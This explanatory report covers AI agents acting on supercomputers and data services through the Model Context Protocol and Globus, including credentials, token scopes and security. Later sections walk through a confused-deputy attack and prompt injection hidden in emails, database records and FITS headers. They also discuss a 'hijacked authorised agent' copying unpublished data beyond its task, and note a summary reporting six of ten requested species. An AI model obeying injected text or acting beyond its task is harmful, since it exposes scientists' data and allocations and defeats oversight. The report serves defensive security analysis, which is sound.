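# AI Agents on Research Infrastructure: Permissions, Security and Trust in Their Results

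## What happens when an AI agent uses research infrastructure through a tool protocol?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Research infrastructure is the equipment that scientists share, often across several institutions, including supercomputers, storage, data services and laboratory instruments. Research centres now let agents work on this equipment directly. A scientist types a request in ordinary English, and the agent fetches the data, writes the code, submits the job to a supercomputer and returns a plot. Agents connect to the equipment mainly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools.

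The agent usually acts with the scientist's own login. A supercomputer centre can therefore identify who is making a request, but it cannot tell from the login whether the request is related to the work the scientist asked for. This causes much of the difficulty in securing agents on research infrastructure.

### Agents, clusters and Globus

A language model only produces text, and the program around it, called the harness, acts on some of that text. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. It may ask a person to approve a call before making it. Anthropic's Claude Desktop and Claude Code are both harnesses, and the same model can be used with either.

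The typical supercomputer is a cluster of many separate computers (nodes) on a fast network, shared by many research groups. To run a program, users write a job script that states how many nodes they need and for how long. They submit it to the scheduler, the software (commonly Slurm or PBS) that decides when and where each job runs. The job then waits in a queue. Once it has run, the scheduler deducts the time from an allocation, a budget of computing time that the centre has granted to a project. If an agent runs a job for six hours on the wrong input, it therefore uses up six hours of a budget that colleagues share, even if it damages nothing.

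Every centre has its own accounts, directory layout, software and scheduler settings. Globus, a set of services run by the University of Chicago, hides some of these differences, and ordinary scripts used it well before agents did. *Linking Scientific Instruments and Computation* (Vescovi, Chard and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Users send requests to Globus services in the cloud, and small programs installed at each site carry them out. With Globus Transfer, a user names a source and a destination. The cloud service starts the copy, monitors its progress and retries if it fails, but the files travel directly between the two sites without passing through the cloud. Globus Compute, still called funcX in 2022, does the same for programs. The user registers a function, names an endpoint (a machine where the Compute software is running) and gets the result back. Globus Search keeps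 catalogues of data and other research records.

All of these rely on Globus Auth, which manages identities and issues access tokens, the time-limited credentials that let a program call a service on a user's behalf. It also issues delegation tokens, which let one service call another for the same user. Vescovi and colleagues report that the whole system reaches tens of thousands of resources in thousands of institutions.

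What an agent can do varies widely between services. Transfer performs one kind of operation, while Compute runs any function it receives. An agent with access to Compute can therefore do anything on the remote machine that code can do under the scientist's account.

### The Model Context Protocol

Without a common protocol, each pairing of an agent with a service needs its own connecting code. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to remove that work and, as Sochat and Milroy (2026), in *Hierarchical Server Architecture for Agentic Science*, recount, donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation in 2025. An MCP server is a program that offers a service, such as file transfer or job submission, to agents. It can offer three things:

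- tools, which are actions the agent can invoke, such as transferring a file or running an analysis;
- resources, which are read-only sources of information, such as a file, a database record or a feed of a machine's status;
- prompts, which are reusable templates, such as a job script with blanks for the job's name and the number of nodes.

Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it needs. The model uses these descriptions to choose among tools.

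The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application the user runs, so in practice it is the harness. It creates one client for each server, and each client communicates only with that server. The host keeps the full conversation and handles consent and the user's decisions about authorisation. A server receives only the information it needs for its own part of the work and cannot see the other servers. This is sensible for privacy, but it also means that a job submission server may receive an instruction to run a function without receiving the request that led to it. Only the host has both the scientist's words and the complete list of calls.

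A local server runs as a process on the user's own machine, while a hosted (or remote) server runs elsewhere and the host reaches it over the web. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives as examples a file-system server that Claude Desktop launches on the same computer, and the software company Sentry's server, which runs on Sentry's platform. A local server can still command a distant supercomputer, because only the translating program runs on the user's machine. The practical difference between the two kinds of server is how they handle credentials. A local server can use tokens that stay on the scientist's laptop, whereas a hosted one must receive, protect and renew tokens for everyone who connects.

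The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has changed quickly. Its July 2026 revision made every request self-contained, so any copy of a server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The tool's name is now in the header of the web request, where a gateway in front of the server can read it and refuse the call. A server can also ask for user input, such as confirmation before deleting data, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. The project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Automated installations inflate this number, and most of the use has nothing to do with science, but MCP is no longer an experiment. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 servers in the company's own directory.

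### Servers for science

The most detailed early account of MCP on research infrastructure is *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (Pan, Chard and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory that includes several of the people behind Globus. The group wrote thin adapters for existing scientific services instead of building new ones. Each adapter translates an agent's tool call into a request that the service already accepts. The group ran the adapters on the user's side because managing login tokens in hosted servers had proved troublesome.

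Three of the servers cover Globus. The Transfer server lets an agent find storage areas, browse directories, move files and track a transfer until it ends. The Compute server runs Python functions and shell commands on remote machines and collects the results. The Search server lets an agent create, fill, query and delete catalogues.

Another server provides the status of two computing centres, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) near Chicago and the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley. An agent can use it to check which machines are up, how long the queues are and when maintenance is due. Octopus is an event service, where programs publish short messages about things that have happened and other programs read them. An agent can publish and read these messages under the user's identity. Garden is a catalogue of scientific machine-learning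 models. An agent can search the catalogue and run the models in the cloud or on a supercomputer.

Rhea, the last of the set, gives agents access to the Galaxy ToolShed, a very large collection of bioinformatics programs. The programs' descriptions would overfill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so Rhea starts with a single tool that accepts a description of what the agent needs. Rhea converts that description into a list of numbers and compares it with similar lists computed from the programs' documentation. It then turns the closest matches into new MCP tools and notifies the agent. The agent can therefore gain new actions in the middle of a task.

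### Plan, resolve, execute

Pan and colleagues describe what happens between a request and its result as three stages. In the plan stage, the language model turns the request into a set of goals that name no particular machine or tool. In the resolve stage, the agent finds for each goal a tool that can achieve it and a computer where that tool can run. In the execute stage, it makes the calls. As a formula:

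W(p) = Execute( Resolve( Plan(p, L), M, S ), Φᵤ )

Here p is the user's prompt, L is the language model, M is the set of MCP servers the agent can use, and S is the set of computing sites it can reach through them. Φᵤ stands for the user's credentials, and W(p) for the complete workflow that the prompt triggers, ending in a final output.

In the resolve stage, the agent must find a site Sᵢ, a capability cⱼ and a server Mₖ for every goal t in the abstract plan T = Plan(p, L). The server in each triple (Sᵢ, cⱼ, Mₖ) must offer the capability, and the site must have everything the capability requires. A server Mₖ consists of a set of capabilities Cₖ (the actions it offers) and an authorisation client Φₖ, which requests permission to use them. Each capability cⱼ has required inputs, expected outputs, a description, and software and hardware requirements. A site Sᵢ consists of its installed software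 Πᵢ and its computing resources Σᵢ. For a server like Rhea, the set of capabilities depends on a search query q, so Pan and colleagues write it as Cₖ(q).

The agent then works through the triples one at a time. For each, it requests authorisation through Φₖ with the credentials Φᵤ and, if the request succeeds, invokes cⱼ on Sᵢ. The workflow succeeds if the plan is coherent and actionable, every goal has a feasible triple, and every call is authorised and completes without error.

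The formula is evaluated once, from the inside out, but real agents can return to earlier stages. Pan and colleagues saw agents submit a transfer with a wrong path, read the resulting error and resubmit it with the right path, going back from execution to resolution. The credentials, Φᵤ, enter only at the last stage and stay the same for every call. The formula has no term for the smaller set of permissions that a particular prompt requires.

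### One request across two supercomputers

One of the group's case studies illustrates these stages. The aim was a phylogenetic analysis, which estimates how a set of organisms descend from common ancestors, using differences between their protein sequences. The proteins belong to the motor that bacteria use to swim. The work ran on two supercomputers, Polaris at ALCF and Perlmutter at NERSC, with Claude Desktop as the harness and Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, as L.

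The long prompt gave the addresses of the Globus endpoints at both centres, the working directories, the installed software, ten bacterial species with a gene for each, and eight numbered steps. The agent therefore had little left to plan. At this stage it reads the prompt and its tool descriptions, and needs no authority from the scientist.

Resolution was also partly done already, since the prompt named the site for most steps. The agent still had to write the code, because Globus Compute has no tool for aligning sequences or building trees. It wrote Python functions that call the right programs, and sent those. Downloading sequences, aligning them and building a tree on Polaris therefore all resolve to the same triple (Polaris, run a function, the Compute server), which makes the triples rather uninformative. These steps differ only in the function the agent wrote.

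During execution the scientist's authority comes into play at nearly every step:

| Step | What the agent decides | What it reads | Where it uses the scientist's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that both centres are online | Whether to proceed | Status reports from the facility server | Barely: the check changes nothing at either centre |
| Download one sequence per species to Polaris | How to word the queries and write the function | Records from NCBI, a public US sequence database | The function runs under the scientist's account and writes to the scientist's directory |
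| Merge and align the sequences | Which of three permitted alignment programs to use, and with what settings | The sequence files and the program's messages | More computing on Polaris |
| Copy the alignment to Perlmutter | The exact path at each end | The status of the transfer | Reading at one centre and writing at another |
| Build trees with FastTree and IQ-TREE on Polaris and RAxML on Perlmutter | How to code the settings that the prompt prescribes | Job status, once a minute, and logs | Computing at both centres, in parallel |
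| Bring the RAxML output back | The paths again | The status of the transfer | Writing to the results directory on Polaris |
| Plot and compare the trees | Layout, labels and what to report | The finished trees | Reading the results |

Some of these decisions are scientific. The prompt left the choice of alignment program to the agent, and that choice can affect the tree. Others are housekeeping. On Polaris, for example, the files sit under a directory called /eagle/, but Globus Transfer treats that directory as the root, so a path that works for a program fails for a transfer unless the prefix is removed. The scientist had warned the agent about this in the prompt. For Pan and colleagues, the main benefit is that the agent writes the connecting code that researchers would otherwise have to write for each pair of tools and each machine.

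The table also shows how much outside material reaches the agent. Database records, program messages and transfer errors all arrive as text alongside the scientist's instructions.

The agent delivered five trees with a written summary, which listed six species where the prompt had named ten.

The other three case studies are simpler. In one, the agent picked a machine-learning model from Garden and used it to find the lowest-energy arrangement of atoms in a copper structure, then in a batch of about fifty more on an Argonne cluster. In another, it wrote and ran quantum-chemistry calculations on Polaris to find the gap between two electron energy levels in each of six solvents for battery electrolytes. In the last, it used Octopus and Globus Search to summarise a day's activity on a shared file system and compare the storage habits of two users. All four case studies are demonstrations by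 the servers' developers, who list the reliability of such workflows as an open problem.

### The Genesis Mission

By late 2026 the same arrangement had become national policy in the United States. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy, which owns the seventeen national laboratories, runs it. According to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), the programme aims to double American scientific productivity and impact within a decade. After one year the department counted 297 research projects across 369 institutions, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from its partners. These figures measure inputs, so they do not show how much of the work agents do.

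*ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026), a slide deck for a networking conference in May 2026, lists Globus Transfer, Auth and Compute as already deployed on the Genesis platform. Court Corley is deputy director of ModCon, the part of the programme that develops shared models and data services. Ian Foster, a co-author of the Pan paper, leads ModCon's work on a common framework for agents, which is meant to handle thousands of models, agents and tool calls at once.

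Corley also describes a demonstration from an April meeting of more than 180 participants. A researcher asked Claude Code, in one sentence, to train a model on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on Polaris. The agent wrote the training program and the job script, logged in to Globus and to the facility's programming interface, moved the files, submitted the job through an MCP server and reported 99.3% accuracy when it finished. This took under two minutes on production systems. Because MNIST is a beginner's exercise with a well-known answer, the demonstration is evidence about the connections rather than the science. In a harder task, a second agent moved a research code called MATEY from the Frontier supercomputer to Polaris and ran a training workload there. It resolved six runtime errors and finished in 55 minutes without manual help.

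The same slides list what did not work. Researchers still needed a separate account at each facility. Staff had to approve Globus identities by hand, which would not scale to the hundred or more teams the programme expected. Agents also misjudged whether a job was stalled or running.

The platform that is supposed to fix this, the American Science Cloud, remains unfinished. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, describes it as a $40 million cloud-like layer over the department's existing computing centres and networks. Its website describes what the platform will do "once deployed", and according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, access is limited to approved teams from the programme's first funding phase. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told FedScoop that funding limits the mission's scale and that making existing datasets ready for AI still requires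 a huge effort (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

None of this has slowed the plans for agents. In early December, Gil said the department was already deploying them across its laboratories and working toward a broader network (Dille, 2026, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*). At SLAC, a national laboratory in California, a project is testing whether a team of agents can reduce the number of physical experiments needed to recover minerals from used batteries (GovCIO, *What Battery Recycling Could Tell Us About AI's Role in Experimentation*).

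Sochat and Milroy, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, go further and propose putting agents on the facility's side too. In their design, which already supports the Genesis Mission, MCP servers run at the level of a single job, a cluster and a whole centre. A user sends a request in plain language instead of writing a job script. An agent at each cluster inspects the machine and reports whether the cluster could do the work, and the agent at the chosen cluster then writes and submits the job. They tested this negotiation on simulated clusters with login checks switched off, and left the detailed design of those checks to other national projects.

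### Permission, purpose and correctness

Suppose that, during the phylogenetic run, the agent had also copied a folder of unpublished data from Polaris to storage at another institution. The scientist's account may well allow such a copy, in which case Globus would have authorised it even though it had no place in the task. The missing species are a different problem, because every call in the actual run may have been within the account's rights and a reasonable part of the task, yet the summary covered only six of the ten species. A correct result can also come from an action that nobody permitted, for example if an agent charges a sound calculation to another project's allocation.

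For anything an agent does on research infrastructure, it helps to ask separately whether the action is permitted, whether it serves the task, and whether the result is correct, because each question needs different evidence. A service can settle permission by checking a token against its own rules. Whether an action serves the task depends on what the scientist asked for, and under MCP that conversation stays with the host, where the facility can't see it. Whether the result is correct is a scientific question that no credential or log of calls can settle. Pan and colleagues define a successful execution as one in which every call is authorised and runs without error, which covers permission but not the other two questions.

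## Whose credentials does the agent use, and what do they permit?

Before a research service acts on a request, it checks who is making the request (authentication) and what that requester may do (authorisation). An agent is a program working for a person, and it usually reaches the service through a second program, the MCP server. Depending on how the developers set up the login, the service may treat the person, the agent or the MCP server as the requester.

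One simple step in the phylogenetic run was copying a finished alignment from Polaris to Perlmutter. The kind of login that allows this also allows much more than copying files.

### One Globus login, step by step

Globus Auth follows two web standards. OAuth 2.0 lets an application use a service on someone's behalf without learning that person's password, and OpenID Connect adds a standard way to report who the person is. For the copy, the application is the MCP server on the scientist's laptop, because that is the program that calls Globus. The login runs as follows, according to the developer guide from Globus:

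1. Before anyone logs in, the developer registers the application. Globus gives it a client ID and records the web addresses to which it may return users after a login.
2. The application opens the scientist's browser at Globus Auth. The link contains the client ID, a return address and the scopes that the application wants. A scope is a named permission to use part of a service.
3. The scientist chooses an institution and logs in there. The institution vouches for the scientist's identity, so Globus never handles the password.
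4. Globus displays the application's name and the scopes it has requested. If the scientist agrees, Globus stores a consent, which is a record that this user has granted this application these scopes. On later logins it skips the screen.
5. Globus returns the browser to the application with a one-time code, and the application exchanges the code for an access token.
6. The application attaches the token to every request it sends to Globus Transfer.
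7. Transfer checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, that Globus Auth issued it for Transfer, and that it covers the requested kind of action. It also checks whether the scientist has rights to the files.

A thief might intercept the code in step 5, so an installed application generates a random string v for each login and sends only its hash, SHA-256(v), in step 2. It sends v itself in step 5, and Globus checks that v produces the same hash. A thief can't work out v from the hash, and so can't use the code. This technique is called PKCE, and MCP requires it too.

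The MCP server stores the scientist's token and adds it to each call, so the language model can use the scientist's access without the token appearing in the conversation. This makes the token harder to leak, but it does not limit what the model does with the access.

Anyone who holds an access token can use it, so services limit how long it lasts. The Globus user guide says tokens typically last an hour or less, but the sample Transfer token in the developer guide lasts 172,800 seconds, or 48 hours. An application can also request a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user. Scientific work needs refresh tokens because a job may wait in a queue for days, but they also allow an agent to act days after the scientist gave consent.

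The scientist can withdraw a consent at any time, and Globus then invalidates the tokens immediately. Some services may still accept them briefly, because Globus advises services to reuse the result of a token check for one to five minutes. Work in progress may also fail and need restarting, according to Globus' *Clients, Scopes, and Consents*, so withdrawing consent is a disruptive way to correct an agent halfway through a job.

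### What permission to transfer includes

To copy a single file, an application requests a Globus Transfer scope named "all", which grants full use of the service. Globus' *API Overview* defines a Transfer task as a batch of copies or deletions, and the same interface lets a program list directories and manage other people's permissions on shared storage.

An MCP server may expose much of this to the model. Glama's *Globus MCP Server*, a directory entry for a server from Purdue University, lists tools for transferring, renaming, removing and deleting files. An agent that should only copy files can therefore also delete them, unless the MCP server or the harness prevents it. The server has a separate login tool for running code through Globus Compute.

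The token's reach also depends on how many identities the scientist has linked. Globus lets people connect, say, a university login and a national laboratory login to one account. Transfer then allows whatever any of those identities may do, plus whatever any group containing one of them may do. If I is the set of linked identities, G(i) the set of groups that identity i belongs to, and R(x) the rights granted to an identity or group x, the rights behind one token are:

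R = ⋃ over i in I of ( R(i) ∪ ⋃ over g in G(i) of R(g) )

A scientist who wants a file moved between two university folders may thus bring laboratory permissions into play as well.

Many collections require a further consent. A collection is a storage area that Globus can reach, such as a directory tree on Perlmutter's file system. Globus' *Detecting data_access* explains that standard mapped collections, in which Globus matches each user to a local account, require a separate scope called data_access. Collections with the stricter "high assurance" setting do not use this scope, nor do guest collections, through which users share folders.

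If the agent tries to copy the alignment before the scientist has given this consent, Transfer rejects the request with a ConsentRequired error that lists the missing scopes. Each scope contains the ID of one collection, so the error for this copy could list two, one for each centre. Glama's *session_consent* describes a tool on Purdue's server for requesting the missing consent. The agent calls the tool with the scopes from the error, a browser window opens, the scientist approves, and the agent repeats the original call.

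These consents do limit the agent, because agreeing to access on Polaris and Perlmutter does not give it access to a mapped collection at a third site. The scientist can also revoke them without revoking the application's other permissions. But each consent covers a whole collection and cannot be restricted to a folder, a direction of copying or a purpose. If the scientist consents so that the agent can write one alignment to Perlmutter, the agent can also read, overwrite and delete anything in that collection that the scientist's account can. The consent request also appears in the middle of a task that the scientist wants finished, which is a poor time to consider what else it permits.

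### The MCP rules of July 2026

With a local MCP server, a user may need only the Globus login. A hosted server needs a second login to identify which of its many users is calling. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, sets out the rules for that login.

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so the facility has to decide to require a login for any server that writes data or uses an allocation. A server that only reports something like queue lengths can reasonably go without one. Servers that communicate over the web should follow the protocol's authorisation rules if they support authorisation. A local server that exchanges messages with the host through standard input and output should not follow those rules, and should take its credentials from settings on the machine.

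A university might host one MCP server in front of a genome archive for all its biologists. An agent's first request arrives without a token, so the server refuses it. The refusal directs the client to the authorisation server, which logs users in and issues tokens. It should also list the scopes that the request needs. The client then runs a browser login much like the Globus one. It must also send the MCP server's address in the "resource" field, so that the authorisation server can issue a token for that address alone. The MCP server must reject any token issued for a different recipient. Binding a token to one address depends on the authorisation server supporting the "resource" field, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* acknowledges, but clients must send the field either way.

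The hosted server must then call the archive. MCP forbids it from accepting the biologist's existing archive token and passing it along, though that would be the easiest design. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the reasons. A thief with a stolen archive token could take data out through the university's server. The archive's logs might attribute the requests to the wrong program, which would mislead investigators. And where several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others.

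The hosted server must therefore obtain a separate token for the archive. Globus Auth provides delegation tokens for this purpose (its user guide calls them dependent tokens). When developers register a service with Globus, they declare which other services it will call, and the consent screen also lists those services. The service can then present a user's token to Globus Auth and receive a new one for, say, Transfer. The new token still represents the user, so Transfer can apply that user's permissions.

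An agent may need more permission as it works. If its token covers reading and it tries to write, the server should refuse and list the scopes that writing requires. The client then requests a new token for the union of the scopes it has already requested, Sₖ, and those in the refusal, C:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ C

Without the union, the new token might allow writing but no longer reading. However, the set of permissions never shrinks under this rule. If the user approves each request, the agent ends a long run with every permission that any step needed, including steps it finished hours earlier.

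Much of this was already in place in the November 2025 revision. The release candidate announced by Model Context Protocol (2026) makes six changes to authorisation. The most important protects clients that deal with many authorisation servers. An attacker who runs one of these servers might trick a client into sending it a login code that a legitimate server had issued. To prevent this, authorisation servers should now include their identifier in the login response, and the client must compare it with the one it recorded at the start. Clients must also keep the credentials from each authorisation server separate, and declare whether they are web or installed applications when they register automatically. The remaining changes clarify how to request refresh tokens, how scopes accumulate and where to find an authorisation server's details.

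The final release also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client registers automatically with an authorisation server and receives an ID. Model Context Protocol's preferred method is now Client ID Metadata Documents, in which the client's ID is a web address where the authorisation server reads the client's details. The old method still works but will be removed in a later version.

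Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the foundation that now oversees the protocol, stresses that none of the six changes is a new idea in OAuth. The rules that bind a token to one server and ban passing it on are older than the revision, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* does not list either. The MCP rules rely on a published Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for binding a token to its recipient, but also on OAuth 2.1 and Client ID Metadata Documents, which are still IETF drafts.

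### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using it for a person who lacks that authority. The university's server could become one, because it can reach the archive on behalf of every biologist who has connected to it. MCP's security guidance describes an attack that works when four conditions hold together:

- The hosted server uses one fixed client ID with the archive, whichever agent is calling.
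- Any client can register itself automatically with the hosted server.
- The archive's login page sets a cookie after a user's first approval, and skips the consent screen when it finds the cookie again.
- The hosted server does not ask the user to approve each new client.

The attack then takes six steps:

1. A biologist connects an ordinary agent and approves the university's server on the archive's consent screen. The archive sets its cookie in the biologist's browser.
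2. An attacker registers a new client with the university's server, and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to return users after login.
3. The attacker sends the biologist a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. The biologist clicks on it. The archive finds the cookie for the server's fixed ID and skips the consent screen.
5. The archive sends a login code to the university's server, which exchanges it for an archive token. The server then creates a code of its own for the client that started the login.
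6. The server sends that code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the archive, through the server, as the biologist.

The request reaches the archive from the server that the biologist approved, and the archive's cookie does not show which client behind that server sent it. Nobody has stolen a password or forged a token.

To fix this, the hosted server must show its own consent page before it sends anyone to the archive. The page must name the client, list the access it requests and show the address that will receive the result. The server must also store each approval by user and client, and accept only a return address that exactly matches the registered one. In the attack above, the login would no longer complete unnoticed, because the biologist would see an unfamiliar client requesting access to the archive. Some people would still approve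 the request.

A hosted server in front of Globus could meet two of the four conditions from the start, because developers register an application once and receive a fixed client ID, and Globus skips the consent screen for people who have already agreed. Globus keeps a record of consents, while MCP's example uses a cookie, but the effect could be the same for someone who is still logged in. If each agent application instead logged in to Globus under its own client ID, users would have to consent to each one, and the attack would fail at the fourth step.

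### Why one group kept its servers local

Pan and colleagues kept their servers on the user's side because a hosted server would have had to manage every user's tokens, prompt the user again whenever a call needed another scope, and keep its own sessions synchronized with the login service. The local servers run in containers that receive credentials only at run time. A wrapper around every Globus call starts a login when necessary and obtains further scopes as the work requires them.

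A local server of this kind holds one person's tokens, and that person sees each login. The attack on the university's server has no obvious target here because no single program holds many people's tokens.

A downloaded MCP server may have access to everything on the scientist's laptop. MCP's guidance describes how attackers could hide a harmful command in the settings that start a server, or tamper with the server itself. Each scientist also has to install updates, and the facility loses the single place where it could inspect calls or switch off a faulty version.

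The 2026 rules remove some of the difficulties of hosting. MCP no longer has its own sessions to synchronise, and the specification now covers how to accumulate scopes and use refresh tokens, which the group had to work out for itself. But a hosted server still has to protect and renew each user's access to the underlying service. Registration is another obstacle, because the Globus developer guide tells developers to register each application through a web form, whereas the preferred method in MCP is now for an authorisation server to look up the client by web address. Globus's official MCP server also runs locally.

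Now that sessions have been removed, a hosted server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the state of a workflow, gives the model an identifier to send back with the next call. Another user who guesses or obtains the identifier could try to take over the workflow. The server must not accept the identifier as proof of identity, and should store the workflow under both the identifier and the user's verified ID.

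Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp* reports that an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization is now stable. It lets an organisation grant its members access to MCP servers through its own login system, so they do not have to authorise each application separately. This suits a single laboratory better than a run across Argonne and Berkeley, where no single organisation manages all the accounts.

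### Borrowed, shared and delegated identities

In all the examples so far, the agent uses the user's identity. A group could instead give it a service account (an account that belongs to an application) or its own identity together with a record of who delegated the work.

| Arrangement | Whose permissions apply | What the service can record | How to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed user identity | The user's, within the granted scopes | The user, and sometimes the application | Revoke the user's consent |
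| Shared service account | Those that data owners have granted to the account | The account | Disable the account for everyone who uses it |
| Agent identity with recorded delegation | Those delegated for the work, which can be fewer than the user's | The agent and the user | Revoke that agent's delegation |

Borrowing a person's credentials is the easiest option to set up. Google Cloud says that on its own MCP servers, an application using a person's identity has the same permissions as that person on all resources, and Google attributes the application's actions to that person. If a scientist later denies having deleted a dataset, nobody can tell from such a record whether the scientist or the agent did it.

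Globus records somewhat more because it issues every token to a registered application. Its records can distinguish a transfer made through an MCP server from one made on the Globus website, but they can't distinguish two agents that use the same server under the same login. When a function is sent to Polaris through Globus Compute, it runs under the scientist's account, and the scheduler can't distinguish it from other work from that account.

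A service account can have much narrower permissions. On Globus, an application can log in as itself and access only what data owners have explicitly shared with its ID. A research group could create such an account for an agent and give it access to a single folder. The official Globus MCP server already accepts these credentials.

When several people share the account, it needs access to everything that any of them needs, so a student might use the agent to obtain a dataset that the student could not open directly. The account is then a confused deputy, even without a malicious link. The Globus user guide advises services against replacing a user's token with their own credentials, because the next service could then no longer apply that user's permissions. An investigator would also have to rely on separate records kept by the agent's operator to find out who requested an action.

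An agent with its own identity avoids this if each token identifies both the agent and the person it works for. OAuth has had a format for such tokens since 2020, when the IETF published its Token Exchange standard. A token can list the user as its subject and the party acting for that user in a separate field. The fields can also be nested to record that one agent called another. The standard leaves each authorisation server to decide when to accept such a delegation.

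Google Cloud now offers Agent Identity, which it describes as a cryptographic identity for each agent. An agent can use it to act for itself or for a user. In research computing, Globus announced in the abstract of an April 2026 conference talk, *ISS26*, that it had expanded Globus Auth to support "non-human agents" and that applications in the Genesis Mission were already using Globus Auth to reach national facilities. The announcement does not establish that a facility can tell a particular agent from the scientist who started it.

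Guidance for research federations, the agreements by which institutions accept each other's logins, has the same gap. The recommendations on token lifetimes from AARC, a series of European projects on access to research infrastructures, cover cases such as a web portal that browses data held on another infrastructure. They exclude delegation in several steps, which AARC associates with automation, and sessions where the user is present only at the start. They therefore don't cover a scientist who starts an agent in the evening and reads the results in the morning, since the scientist is present only at the start and the agent's work often involves delegation in several steps too.

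MCP itself does not require a separate identity for the agent. Since July, clients should send their name and version with every request, which will help anyone reading the logs. But the client supplies this information, so a dishonest program can send a false name.

### What a valid token cannot show

Suppose again that the agent copies a folder of unpublished data as well as the alignment. If the scientist has consented to the use of both collections and has rights to the files, Transfer allows the second copy for the same reasons as the first.

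A better delegation record would show that a particular agent made both copies for this scientist, but not whether the scientist had asked for the second copy, the agent had misunderstood the task, or text in a downloaded record had diverted the agent. Narrower scopes could block some unwanted copies, but only if someone had worked out in advance which folders the agent needed for the task.

A Globus Transfer request specifies the two collections and the file paths. The task record also has a label field, but it is empty in Globus's own example, and any label would contain only what the requesting program wrote. The scientist's consent does not show that the scientist approved the agent's choice of the second folder, because it was given before the agent made that choice.

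## How can text that an agent reads turn it against its user?

Prompt injection is text in material that an agent reads, such as a file or a web page, that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It can lead an agent to copy a folder that nobody asked it to copy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, gives an example. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, sends the messages to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

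Scientific data can contain such text too. In the phylogenetic run, the agent downloaded records from a public sequence database, to which researchers worldwide submit entries. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of instructions hidden in the header of a FITS file, a standard format for astronomical images. An agent may well read these headers line by line, which few astronomers do.

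### Why models confuse data with instructions

Before each step, the harness combines the developer's standing instructions s, the user's request u and the results of earlier tool calls d₁, …, dₙ. It sends them to the model as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The model then writes its output one token at a time, and computes the probability of each new token yₜ from everything that precedes it:

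P(yₜ | s, u, d₁, …, dₙ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The harness marks where each part of the model's input begins and who supplied it, and developers train models to follow the user and distrust commands inside tool results. But the marks are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and training only makes the model less likely to obey those commands. A sentence in a log file can still affect which tool the model calls next. Database designers solved a similar problem by letting programs send commands and user input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command, but language models have no such separate channel.

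An agent can't ignore every instruction in the material it reads, because it needs to follow many of them. It may need to add a missing option recommended in a compiler message, or run the installation commands in a README file. One group of agents relied on compiler errors and build logs to decide what to do next as it built and repaired more than 200 software packages for supercomputers. To be useful and safe, an agent must follow the instructions that serve the user's task and disregard the rest. Both kinds can look the same, so the agent has to judge from the meaning of the text and its knowledge of the task.

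### The hijacked authorised agent

Jie Li of Texas Tech University, who also led the study that mentions FITS headers, examines this problem on supercomputers in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026). Li uses the term "hijacked authorised agent" for an agent that acts outside its task because of something it read during ordinary work. The agent is still authorised because its credentials remain valid throughout, and the account and tool settings allow everything it does.

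This position paper defines a threat and proposes a research programme. It reports no experiments or attack rates, so it can't show how likely such an attack is.

Li assumes that the user deliberately started the agent for a specific task, with valid and correctly configured access, and that the scheduler, the cluster's control systems and any monitoring software are trustworthy. Li also assumes that the attacker has no administrator access, has not altered the model, and can only influence content that the agent will read, run or receive. These assumptions exclude ordinary break-ins, such as those using a stolen password, which are failures of access control and need different remedies.

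Li lists five footholds from which an attacker could influence this content. The last column of the table adds who might have each foothold.

| What the attacker can influence | Examples on a cluster | Who might be able to |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific file | A simulation log, a metadata field, a README, a results file | Anyone whose data the group downloads |
| Output connected with the scheduler | A job's printed output or error messages, an accounting note | A collaborator whose job writes to the same place |
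| A tool's description or output | A build helper, a file converter, an MCP server | Whoever wrote or maintains the tool |
| Shared storage or the shared state of a node | Scratch space, a cache, a collaboration folder | Another user with permission to write there |
| Another agent | A message or an intermediate file | Someone who has already hijacked that agent |

Most of these people need no special skill or access. A postdoc who has left a group may still be able to write to its shared folder.

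Li then groups the dangers into five attack surfaces by where the text enters the work and what a diverted agent can do from there. On a shared file system, an attacker can leave text in a results file or cache for a later agent to read, so the attacker and the victim don't have to be logged in at the same time.

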